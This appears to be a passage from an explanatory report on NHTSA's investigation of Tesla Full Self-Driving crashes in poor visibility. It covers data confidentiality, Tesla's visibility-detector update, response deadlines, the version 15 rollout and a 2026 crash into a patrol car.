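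NHTSA has asked Tesla for the videos, vehicle logs and software versions that such a reconstruction needs, but outsiders are unlikely to get them. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the regulator to withhold marked parts of its data on eight reported incidents. In a separate case, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and version data are confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that releasing data on the cars' operational design domain would do harm. If those data become public, they may help testers tell whether a crash happened in conditions Tesla designed the system for.

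Tesla analysed the nine crashes itself and told NHTSA that an update to its visibility detector may have affected three of them had it been installed at the time. This doesn't mean the update would have prevented those three crashes, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts to it, and a recording of the crash can't show what the driver would have done. Tesla began developing the update the day after it reported the fatal crash. If its engineers used that crash or any of the others to design the update, those crashes are also an easier test than new ones would be.

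Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for crash-by-crash data, photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The figures for fog and glare were still due on 12 August. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public.

The software has also changed since the crashes. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD to early users in November 2026. The release notes list improved speed handling in bad weather but include no figure for the improvement. The nine crashes are still useful test scenarios for the new version, but they don't show how often it fails.

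In a more recent crash, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or established that any visual limitation caused the crash. A tester could reasonably add flares and flashing lights to a night-time test because road cars encounter them. But it would be premature to cite this crash as evidence that these lights blind the cameras, since the car's logs may show that the images were clear or that FSD was off.
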